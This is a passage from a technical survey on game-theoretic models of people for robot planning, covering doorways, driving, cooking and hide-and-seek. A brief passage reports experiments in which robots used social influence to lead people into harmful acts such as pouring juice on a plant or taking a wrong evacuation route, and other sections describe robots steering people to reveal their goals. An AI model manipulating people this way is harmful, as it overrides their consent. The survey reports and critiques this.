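The probabilities are harder to adapt. The solver holds $b(\theta)$ fixed while it chooses the robot's plan. This makes sense for destinations, since a pedestrian is unlikely to choose a different side of the road just because a car slows down. But a pedestrian who was about to yield may well go first when they see the car slowing. The probability of each strategy therefore depends on the plan, which the formulation doesn't account for.

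### Choosing actions that reveal an objective

A contingency game does not search for actions that would make the person's intent clear sooner, because the branching time is also fixed while the solver runs. *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for such actions.

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player leads and the other responds after seeing the leader's choice. Suppose the robot leads at the doorway. If it goes, the person can collide at a cost of 10 or wait at a cost of 2, so they wait and the robot's cost is 0. If it waits, the person goes and the robot's cost is 2. The robot would therefore go, so moving first selects one of the doorway's two stable equilibria.

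Ward and colleagues' leader has a list of possible objectives for the follower. For each objective $i$, it predicts the follower's average position and velocity $\xi^i_t$ at each time step, with covariance $\Lambda^i_t$. It then chooses its own controls $u$ to make the two most similar predictions as different as possible:

$$\max_u\ \min_{i \neq j}\ \sum_t (\xi^i_t - \xi^j_t)^\top \big[(\Lambda^i_t)^{-1} + (\Lambda^j_t)^{-1}\big] (\xi^i_t - \xi^j_t) .$$

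The matrix in brackets gives a difference more weight where the follower's movement is less noisy. The full problem also penalises abrupt changes in the leader's controls.

In one test, a driving assistant suggests a trajectory and has to infer whether the driver prefers to go slower, go faster or follow the suggestion. Suppose the slow driver aims for 85% of the suggested speed and the fast one for 115%. Their target speeds differ by 0.06 metres per second if the assistant suggests 0.2, and by 0.12 if it suggests 0.4. Doubling the gap makes the squared difference four times as large, so the assistant can learn more about the driver from a faster suggestion.

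In the other test, a rover follows one of three rovers that the leader controls. The leader sends the three in different directions to find out which one the other rover is following.

Ward and colleagues ran 100 simulations and compared the method with random movements. In the pursuit game, the error in the leader's belief became orders of magnitude smaller. In the driving game, the method had a clear advantage only after six seconds, partly because the road limited what the assistant could suggest.

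The tests had no human participants. The method leaves out collision avoidance and assumes the follower does not try to mislead the leader.

### Cooking and hide-and-seek

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* adds the robot's own task to the calculation. Its robot looks for *critical decision points*, states where people with different goals would take different next actions. The designers supply several ways of pursuing each goal, and the robot averages over them to predict the person's next action. Two ways of making the same omelette therefore do not create a decision point unless they also help distinguish the omelette from another dish.

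In the first task, a simulated person and a robot took turns to cook one of 30 recipes. The robot favoured steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. Once those steps were done, the person had to do something more specific, which showed the robot what they were making. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average.

| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Decision points, taking earlier actions into account | 0.70 |
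| Choosing the most informative action | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Inferring the goal without steering the person | 11.0 |

The second row shows that a robot can learn efficiently and still be a poor assistant. The robot in that row took actions that narrowed down the goals but didn't help with the actual recipe, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie.

In hide-and-seek, the robot first let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a decision point. It then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. It caught simulated hiders sooner than both comparison methods in all four environments. With real robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, 39 and 24 fewer than the comparison methods.

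The study had no outside participants. In the tests with real robots, one of the researchers played the cook or controlled the hider, and the team did not ask anyone what they thought of being steered. A real cook might be annoyed that the robot keeps fetching spoons. The researchers also assumed that people make no mistakes, and the cooking task did not allow either side to wait, although a real cook might wait to see what the robot does.

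### What the information is worth

The doorway example gives a limit on the penalty a robot should accept to get information. In the merging case, a robot that gave the person a 43% chance of going first did best to wait, with a penalty of 3. If it knew the person's strategy, it would wait only when they were going first and otherwise go with no penalty, for an average penalty of 0.43 × 3, or about 1.3. Learning about the strategy can therefore reduce the average penalty by at most about 1.7. If edging forward adds more than that in delay, risk and inconvenience to the person, the robot should not do it.

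The robot accounts for the person's inconvenience only if its designers include it in the cost function. Ward and colleagues' leader drops its usual objective while it is learning. Hu and Fisac's planner limits its probing, but based on the robot's own expected cost, which need not include the driver's.

People may not resist a robot's influence. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) describes experiments in which robots led people to pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. These robots used social influence rather than motion planning, but the results are still a reason not to treat compliance as consent.

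Probing is also less reliable for strategies than for objectives. If the robot edges into the doorway and the person stops, they may have already planned to yield, or they may have planned to go first until the robot moved. The robot learns how the person responds to its movement, but not necessarily what they would have done without it.

### People who fit no hypothesis

A distracted driver may fit none of the robot's hypotheses, but, as in the crossing case, their probabilities would still add up to 1. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a safety monitor that detects the poor fit and makes the robot more cautious.

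The monitor takes over from the robot's planner when a collision becomes hard to avoid. The traditional version computes every state from which the other driver could force a collision no matter what the robot does. It assumes the driver might do anything the car is capable of, so the robot often brakes for very unlikely dangers.

Tian and colleagues narrow down what the driver might do. Their model has two unknowns: the driver's role in a Stackelberg game, $\lambda$, which is "lead" or "follow", and the noisy-rationality parameter $\beta$. The costs are known, with weights from inverse reinforcement learning on recorded traffic. The monitor repeats four steps:

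1. It predicts the driver's movement for both roles. A follower responds to the robot's plan, and a leader expects the robot to respond to theirs.
2. It compares the predictions with the driver's actual movement $u_H$ and updates the joint belief, $b(\lambda, \beta) \propto p(u_H \mid \lambda, \beta)\, b(\lambda, \beta)$.
3. It discards future movements with a probability below 0.001 and finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering among the rest.
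4. It looks up the unsafe states for a driver limited to those controls.

The role is a strategy, and $\beta$ measures how far the robot can trust the model. Tian and colleagues use three values of $\beta$. Suppose that a follower's costs are 0 for braking, 1 for keeping speed and 2 for accelerating. Noisy rationality then gives these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | Brakes | Keeps speed | Accelerates |
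|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | nearly 1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Suppose a leader's costs are the reverse, and the robot starts with equal belief in all six combinations. If the driver keeps braking, the robot becomes confident that they are a follower with a high $\beta$. After 12 observations, it gives acceleration a probability below 0.001 and stops guarding against it. If the driver then keeps their speed once, the robot's belief in $\beta = 20$ drops sharply, because that action was almost impossible at that value, and the robot guards against every action again.

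In this example, the robot needs 12 observations to trust a driver but only one to lose that trust, which is sensible for a safety system. The approach is weakest when a driver's first unexpected action is the dangerous one, because the robot has just stopped guarding against it.

The model may fit badly because the driver is erratic or because the cost weights are wrong, and a low $\beta$ does not distinguish between the two. The robot should widen its safety margin in either case.

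### Results with simulated and recorded drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated merges at a roundabout and lane changes on a highway, with 20 interactions per test. Some drivers followed the model, some followed it with noise, and some held their controls constant as if distracted. The table gives the override rate, which measures how often the monitor took over from the planner.

| Driver | Roundabout, traditional monitor | Roundabout, new monitor | Highway, traditional monitor | Highway, new monitor |
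|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The new monitor intervened much less than the traditional one when drivers behaved as modelled, and about as often when they were distracted. No collisions occurred with either monitor. Each test had only 20 interactions, so this result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% for any one type of driver.

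The robot needed both $\beta$ and a model in which drivers respond to it. When Tian and colleagues removed $\beta$, so that the robot always relied on its prediction of the driver's role, 25% of the interactions with distracted drivers ended in a collision. When they kept $\beta$ but used a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions. However, the override rate at the roundabout was 24.7 even with drivers who were making room, because the robot treated their cooperation as unpredictable behavior.

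The researchers also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The new monitor classified fewer of these interactions as unsafe than the traditional one. But real drivers still entered states that the new monitor would have prevented, even when it was given the range of controls the other driver was about to use. Part of its remaining caution therefore comes from the worst-case calculation, which assumes that the other driver will use those controls to cause a collision.

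## A doorway met many times: people who are learning about the robot

Tian and colleagues' monitor makes a robot more cautious when a driver stops behaving as modelled. Someone who meets the same robot every day may change their behaviour because they have learned something about it. Most of the methods so far assume that people already know the robot's objective and keep to one strategy.

The doorway game shows how learning can change a habit. Let $p$ be the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will go. Going costs the person $10p$ on average and waiting costs $2p + 3(1-p)$, so they should go only if $p$ is below 3/11, or about 27%. Suppose $p$ is the share of past encounters in which the robot went. After eight encounters the robot has gone twice, so $p$ is 25% and the person goes. In the ninth encounter the robot goes too, the two nearly collide, and $p$ rises to 33%. From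 then on the person waits. This leaves the doorway free, so the robot goes every time, which raises $p$ to 40% and then 45%.

After one bad encounter, they have switched from "person first" to "person yields", although nobody's objective has changed. A robot that expected the person to repeat their usual behaviour would have been wrong from the tenth encounter on.

### Predicting what the person expects

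*Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want. *AToM* applies this idea to motion prediction. The method assumes the person has a simplified picture of the encounter, because if the person could foresee the robot's real plan, the prediction and the plan would depend on each other.

In this picture, each agent $i$ has a top speed $v_i$ and minimises a cost of roughly this form:

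$$J_i = \sum_t \Big[ \lVert x_{i,t} - g_i \rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_{i,t} \rVert_R^2 + w \sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\, d_i - \lVert x_{i,t} - x_{j,t} \rVert) \Big].$$

The terms penalise distance from the goal $g_i$, effort, and coming closer to others than the preferred distance $d_i$. A similar term covers walls. Every agent's goal is known, so the unknown $\theta$ contains a top speed and a preferred distance for each agent. The robot's two values are the person's estimates of its top speed and preferred distance, and they can be wrong.

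At every time step, the robot does three things:

1. It solves the game for its current estimate of $\theta$. The solution contains a predicted path for the person and the path that the person expects the robot to take.
2. It plans around the person's predicted path and carries out the first action.
3. It compares both predicted paths with what the person and the robot actually did, and corrects $\theta$ with an unscented Kalman filter, as LUCIDGames does.

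In an invented example, the person is 4 metres from the door and walks at 1 metre per second, while the robot is 3 metres away. If the person thinks the robot can move as fast as they do, they expect it to arrive a second before them, so they slow down. After a few encounters they learn that its top speed is 0.6 metres per second. It would need 5 seconds to reach the door, so they go first, although their objective hasn't changed.

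The filter adds random drift to $\theta$ between updates, so the robot can follow a person who changes. But the model cannot predict which way they will change, such as the switch in the ninth encounter above.

Step 3 also has a weakness, because it counts the robot's own movement as evidence about the person's belief. Only the person's movement can reveal that belief. The estimated belief therefore moves towards the robot's true behaviour whether or not the person has noticed that behaviour. Someone looking at their phone, for example, may have learned nothing.

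### Simulated habits and real ones

*AToM* simulated two agents swapping places, overtaking in a corridor, and a doorway. The researchers set in advance how the simulated people would change. In the eight rounds of swapping places, for instance, the person walked faster and kept less distance each time. The comparison methods were a constant-velocity model, two neural networks trained on pedestrian data, and the Social Force model, which treats goals, walls and other people as forces that pull or push a pedestrian.

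In the swapping and corridor tests, AToM had the lowest prediction error and was the only method whose error fell over the rounds. One of the neural networks predicted that people would walk straight toward their goals, so the robot made large detours. With either constant-velocity prediction or the other network, the robot took shorter paths but came much closer to people.

At the doorway, the simulated person went from cautious to cooperative to aggressive over 15 rounds. With Social Force predictions, the robot came within half a metre of the person in seven rounds, which counted as a collision. With AToM, it waited when the person was going first, and it reached its goal sooner.

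These results show that the filter can track changes in speed and distance. They can't show that it recovers beliefs, because the simulated people followed a schedule and had no beliefs about the robot.

The researchers then recruited ten people who had never interacted with the robot. Each walked 20 times through a doorway that the robot also had to use, with no other instructions. The paper describes two participants in detail. One always went first after round 5. The other went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot reached its goal faster in the stretches where a participant behaved consistently.

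None of the 200 rounds ended in a collision. If the rounds were independent, this would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 1.5%, but 20 rounds with the same person are not independent. The study also had no comparison method, so the improvement may have come from participants settling into habits, which would also have helped a robot that expected each person to do what they did last time.

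The second participant's switch has at least three explanations. They may have stopped caring about getting through quickly, which is a change of objective. They may have changed their mind about what the robot would do. Or they and the robot may have shifted to the other equilibrium, as in the nine-encounter example. The method finds one equilibrium for each $\theta$, so it has to represent all three as changes in speed and preferred distance. The robot was also adapting, and its hesitation or confidence may have helped form the habits it was learning. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot, people seemed to adapt more easily to robots that did not change.

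### Mistaking ignorance for hurry

At a doorway, the robot may be learning about the person while the person learns about the robot. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) studies this situation with two agents that each know their own cost and estimate the other's. Many methods, including LUCIDGames, simplify the problem by assuming the other agent is fully informed.

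An invented rule shows what goes wrong. Rate each party's hurry from 0 to 10, and suppose that in equilibrium each one's speed in metres per second is

$$1.0 + 0.1 \times \text{own hurry} - 0.05 \times \text{the other's hurry, as they estimate it}.$$

The person's hurry is 6 and the robot's is 8, but the person thinks the robot's is 4. The person walks at 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4.

If the robot assumes that the person knows its hurry is 8, it expects them to slow down by 0.4 for it. It then infers from their speed of 1.4 that their own hurry is also 8. The person is walking fast partly because they don't know how much of a hurry the robot is in, but the robot attributes all of that speed to their own hurry. If it instead uses the person's actual estimate of its hurry, which is 4, it correctly infers that the person's hurry is 6.

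The person can make the same mistake about the robot. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 4 for the person, and each party then revises its estimate to fit the speed it observes:

| | Robot's estimate of the person (true value 6) | Person's estimate of the robot (true value 8) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 |
| One update, treating the other as fully informed | 8 | 9 |
| A second update of the same kind | 5.5 | 7 |
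| One update, allowing for what the other believes | 6 | 8 |

To see where this leads, write $e_H$ for the error in the robot's estimate of the person and $e_R$ for the error in the person's estimate of the robot. Let $c$ be how strongly each reacts to the other's hurry compared with their own, which is 0.5 here. If each update corrects a fraction $\alpha$ of the mismatch in speed, treating the other as fully informed gives

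$$e_H \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,e_H - \alpha c\, e_R, \qquad e_R \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,e_R - \alpha c\, e_H .$$

Each party's error affects the other's next estimate. The errors shrink after some overshooting when $c = 0.5$, but grow when $c = 1.5$. Suppose $c = 1.5$, the robot overestimates the person's hurry by 4, and the person underestimates the robot's by 4. A full correction makes both errors 6, and the next makes them 9. Correcting by half each time makes them 5 and then 6.25, so learning more slowly only delays the failure.

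If each allows for the other's beliefs, the second term disappears from both equations. Each error then shrinks by the fraction $\alpha$ at every update, whatever $c$ is.

### Keeping track of the other's estimate

The robot cannot see the person's estimate of its hurry. N-PACE, Soltanian and Zhang's method, reconstructs it by assuming that the robot knows where the estimate started and how the person updates it. Write $\pi_H$ for the action the game predicts for the person in state $s$, and $a_H$ for what they do. The usual update is

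$$\hat\theta_H \leftarrow \hat\theta_H - \alpha\, \big(\pi_H(s;\, \hat\theta_H, \theta_R) - a_H\big)^\top \nabla_{\hat\theta_H}\, \pi_H(s;\, \hat\theta_H, \theta_R).$$

N-PACE replaces the robot's true parameter $\theta_R$ with $\hat\theta_R$, the person's current estimate of it. The robot then updates $\hat\theta_R$ too, by calculating what the person would conclude from the robot's latest action. If the robot and the person start with the same two estimates and update them in the same way, they will continue to agree on both without telling each other anything.

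Soltanian and Zhang prove that the estimates converge when each agent's action depends linearly on its own parameter, the updates are small enough, and the interaction is varied enough to reveal the parameters. Noise in the observations leaves some error. Under the same conditions, a method that treats the other agent as fully informed can fail to converge, whatever the size of the updates.

All the experiments with N-PACE are simulated, including those with a "human". In one, a simulated person turns a lunar lander while an autonomous agent controls the thrust. The person knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, and the agent knows only the vertical position. With N-PACE, they landed near the site. When each assumed that the other knew both coordinates, their estimates overshot and the lander came down elsewhere.

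In the largest test, two cars crossed at an intersection 300 times. Each car's weight on avoiding the other was random and unknown to the other car.

| What each car does | Collisions in 300 runs | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the other's cost | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Treats the other as fully informed | 13 | 1.59 s |
| Uses N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 s |
| Uses N-PACE and signals its own cost | 0 | 1.50 s |
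| Plans for the worst possible cost | 2 | 1.65 s |

If N-PACE were no safer than treating the other as fully informed, a difference as large as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The difference between 4 and 0 is weaker evidence.

A car signals by adding $\eta\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta \rVert^2$ to its cost, where $\theta$ is its own parameter and $\hat\theta$ is the other car's estimate of $\theta$ after seeing its next action. The larger $\eta$ is, the more the car favours actions that make its objective clear. It acts to show its own objective, unlike Ward and colleagues' leader, which acts to learn another agent's. The cars in the table used $\eta = 1$, and signalling took about 12% more control effort than N-PACE alone.

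*PACE* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025), which presents an earlier method for linear systems, shows how badly the fully informed assumption can fail. A simulated driver and a machine shared the steering of a car, and each started with a random guess about the other's cost function. With PACE, the estimates came within 20% of the true values in all 500 runs. When each side treated the other as fully informed, 85% of runs failed to converge, and the steering could become unstable.

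### When the robot has the wrong model of learning

N-PACE requires knowledge of how the other agent learns. Two cars from the same manufacturer could meet this requirement, but a robot does not know what a stranger thought of it beforehand or how quickly they change their mind.

Soltanian and Zhang tested this in a lane merge. Each car's assumption about the other's starting estimate was off by up to 70%. In all 50 runs, N-PACE still converged to the true costs and outperformed the usual update, which had led to a collision in the 2025 version of their paper. With larger errors than these, it began to diverge. N-PACE also converged in 50 runs in which each car was wrong by up to 55% about the other's initial uncertainty, which determines how fast the other learns.

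These tests changed the numbers in the learning rule but kept the rule itself. A person might learn suddenly rather than gradually, ignoring the robot for a week and then changing their mind after one near miss. Soltanian and Zhang suggest learning the rule from data, which would require recordings of the same people over many encounters.

### What one driver thinks another wants

Instead of modelling how beliefs change, an observer can try to infer what they are at the moment. The methods in the highway case assume that drivers know one another's costs, which Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?*, call level-1 inference. Their level-2 inverse game gives each agent $i$ its own set of parameters,

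$$\Theta^i = \{\theta^{i},\, \theta^{i,j}\},$$

where $\theta^i$ is its objective and $\theta^{i,j}$ is what it believes agent $j$'s objective to be. Each agent solves the game defined by its own set and carries out its part of the solution. The observed movement therefore combines parts of different equilibria. The observer looks for the sets that best reproduce it, by differentiating through a solver for each agent's game.

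The doorway rule shows how level-1 inference can recover the wrong costs. The person, whose hurry is 6, still thinks the robot's is 4 and walks at 1.4. The robot, whose hurry is 8, correctly thinks the person's is 6 and moves at 1.5. An observer who assumes that both are fully informed solves two equations for two unknowns and gets a hurry of 8.7 for the person and 9.3 for the robot. These values reproduce both speeds exactly, so the observer has no sign that they are wrong.

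Khan and colleagues simulated a similar misunderstanding between two cars on a two-lane road 4 metres wide. Both cars want to drive in the middle of the top lane, 1 metre from the edge. One is already there, and the other starts beside it in the bottom lane. The car in the top lane wrongly believes that the other wants to stay in the bottom lane, and the other is also wrong about the first car's goal. They block each other for a while before the car in the bottom lane moves over.

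During the deadlock, level-1 inference put both cars' preferred position near the middle of the road, about 2 metres from the edge. Level-2 inference initially gave the same wrong estimate. The observer's starting guess was also 2 metres, so part of the error may be due to a lack of evidence. Once the car changed lanes, both methods found the correct position of 1 metre, but only level-2 inference could show that the cars had misunderstood each other.

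The researchers also ran 64 simulations with different beliefs. The lane change often succeeded despite a misunderstanding, though sometimes with an abrupt swerve. In other runs the cars were deadlocked for a time or never got past each other.

Level-2 inference always fits at least as well as level-1, because it includes shared knowledge as a special case. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues prove a lower bound on level-1 error that depends on how much the agents' views differ. They also prove that the level-2 problem can have several local solutions even in these simple games.

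### More beliefs than the data can settle

The extra flexibility means that one observed speed can have several explanations. At the doorway, a speed of 1.4 fits a person with a hurry of 6 who thinks the robot's is 4, but it fits equally well a hurry of 5 with a belief of 2, or a hurry of 8 with a belief of 8. Seeing the person use the doorway alone would distinguish these cases. If they walked at 1.6, their hurry would be 6, and the 0.2 by which they slow down for the robot would then show that they believe the robot's hurry is 4.

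Such evidence can also disappear. In the lane change, the observer recovered the merging car's belief about the other car, but not the exact value of the other car's belief. By then the cars were far enough apart that this belief no longer affected how they drove. Khan and colleagues' method returns a single estimate, and they leave weighing several explanations to future work.

The number of unknowns also grows quickly. With one cost parameter per agent, two agents have two objectives and four level-2 parameters. Including what each believes about the other's beliefs brings the number to eight. For five agents, the corresponding numbers are 5, 25 and 125. These counts don't include the choice of equilibrium.

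A designer therefore has to limit how many layers of beliefs about beliefs the robot models. In AToM, the person assumes that the robot shares their view of the interaction. In level-2 games, each driver acts as if the others agreed with its view of everyone's costs, even when that view is wrong. N-PACE needs no further layers as long as the person and the robot started from the same estimates. If they did not, the person's belief about the robot's belief matters again, and the robot has no separate estimate of it.
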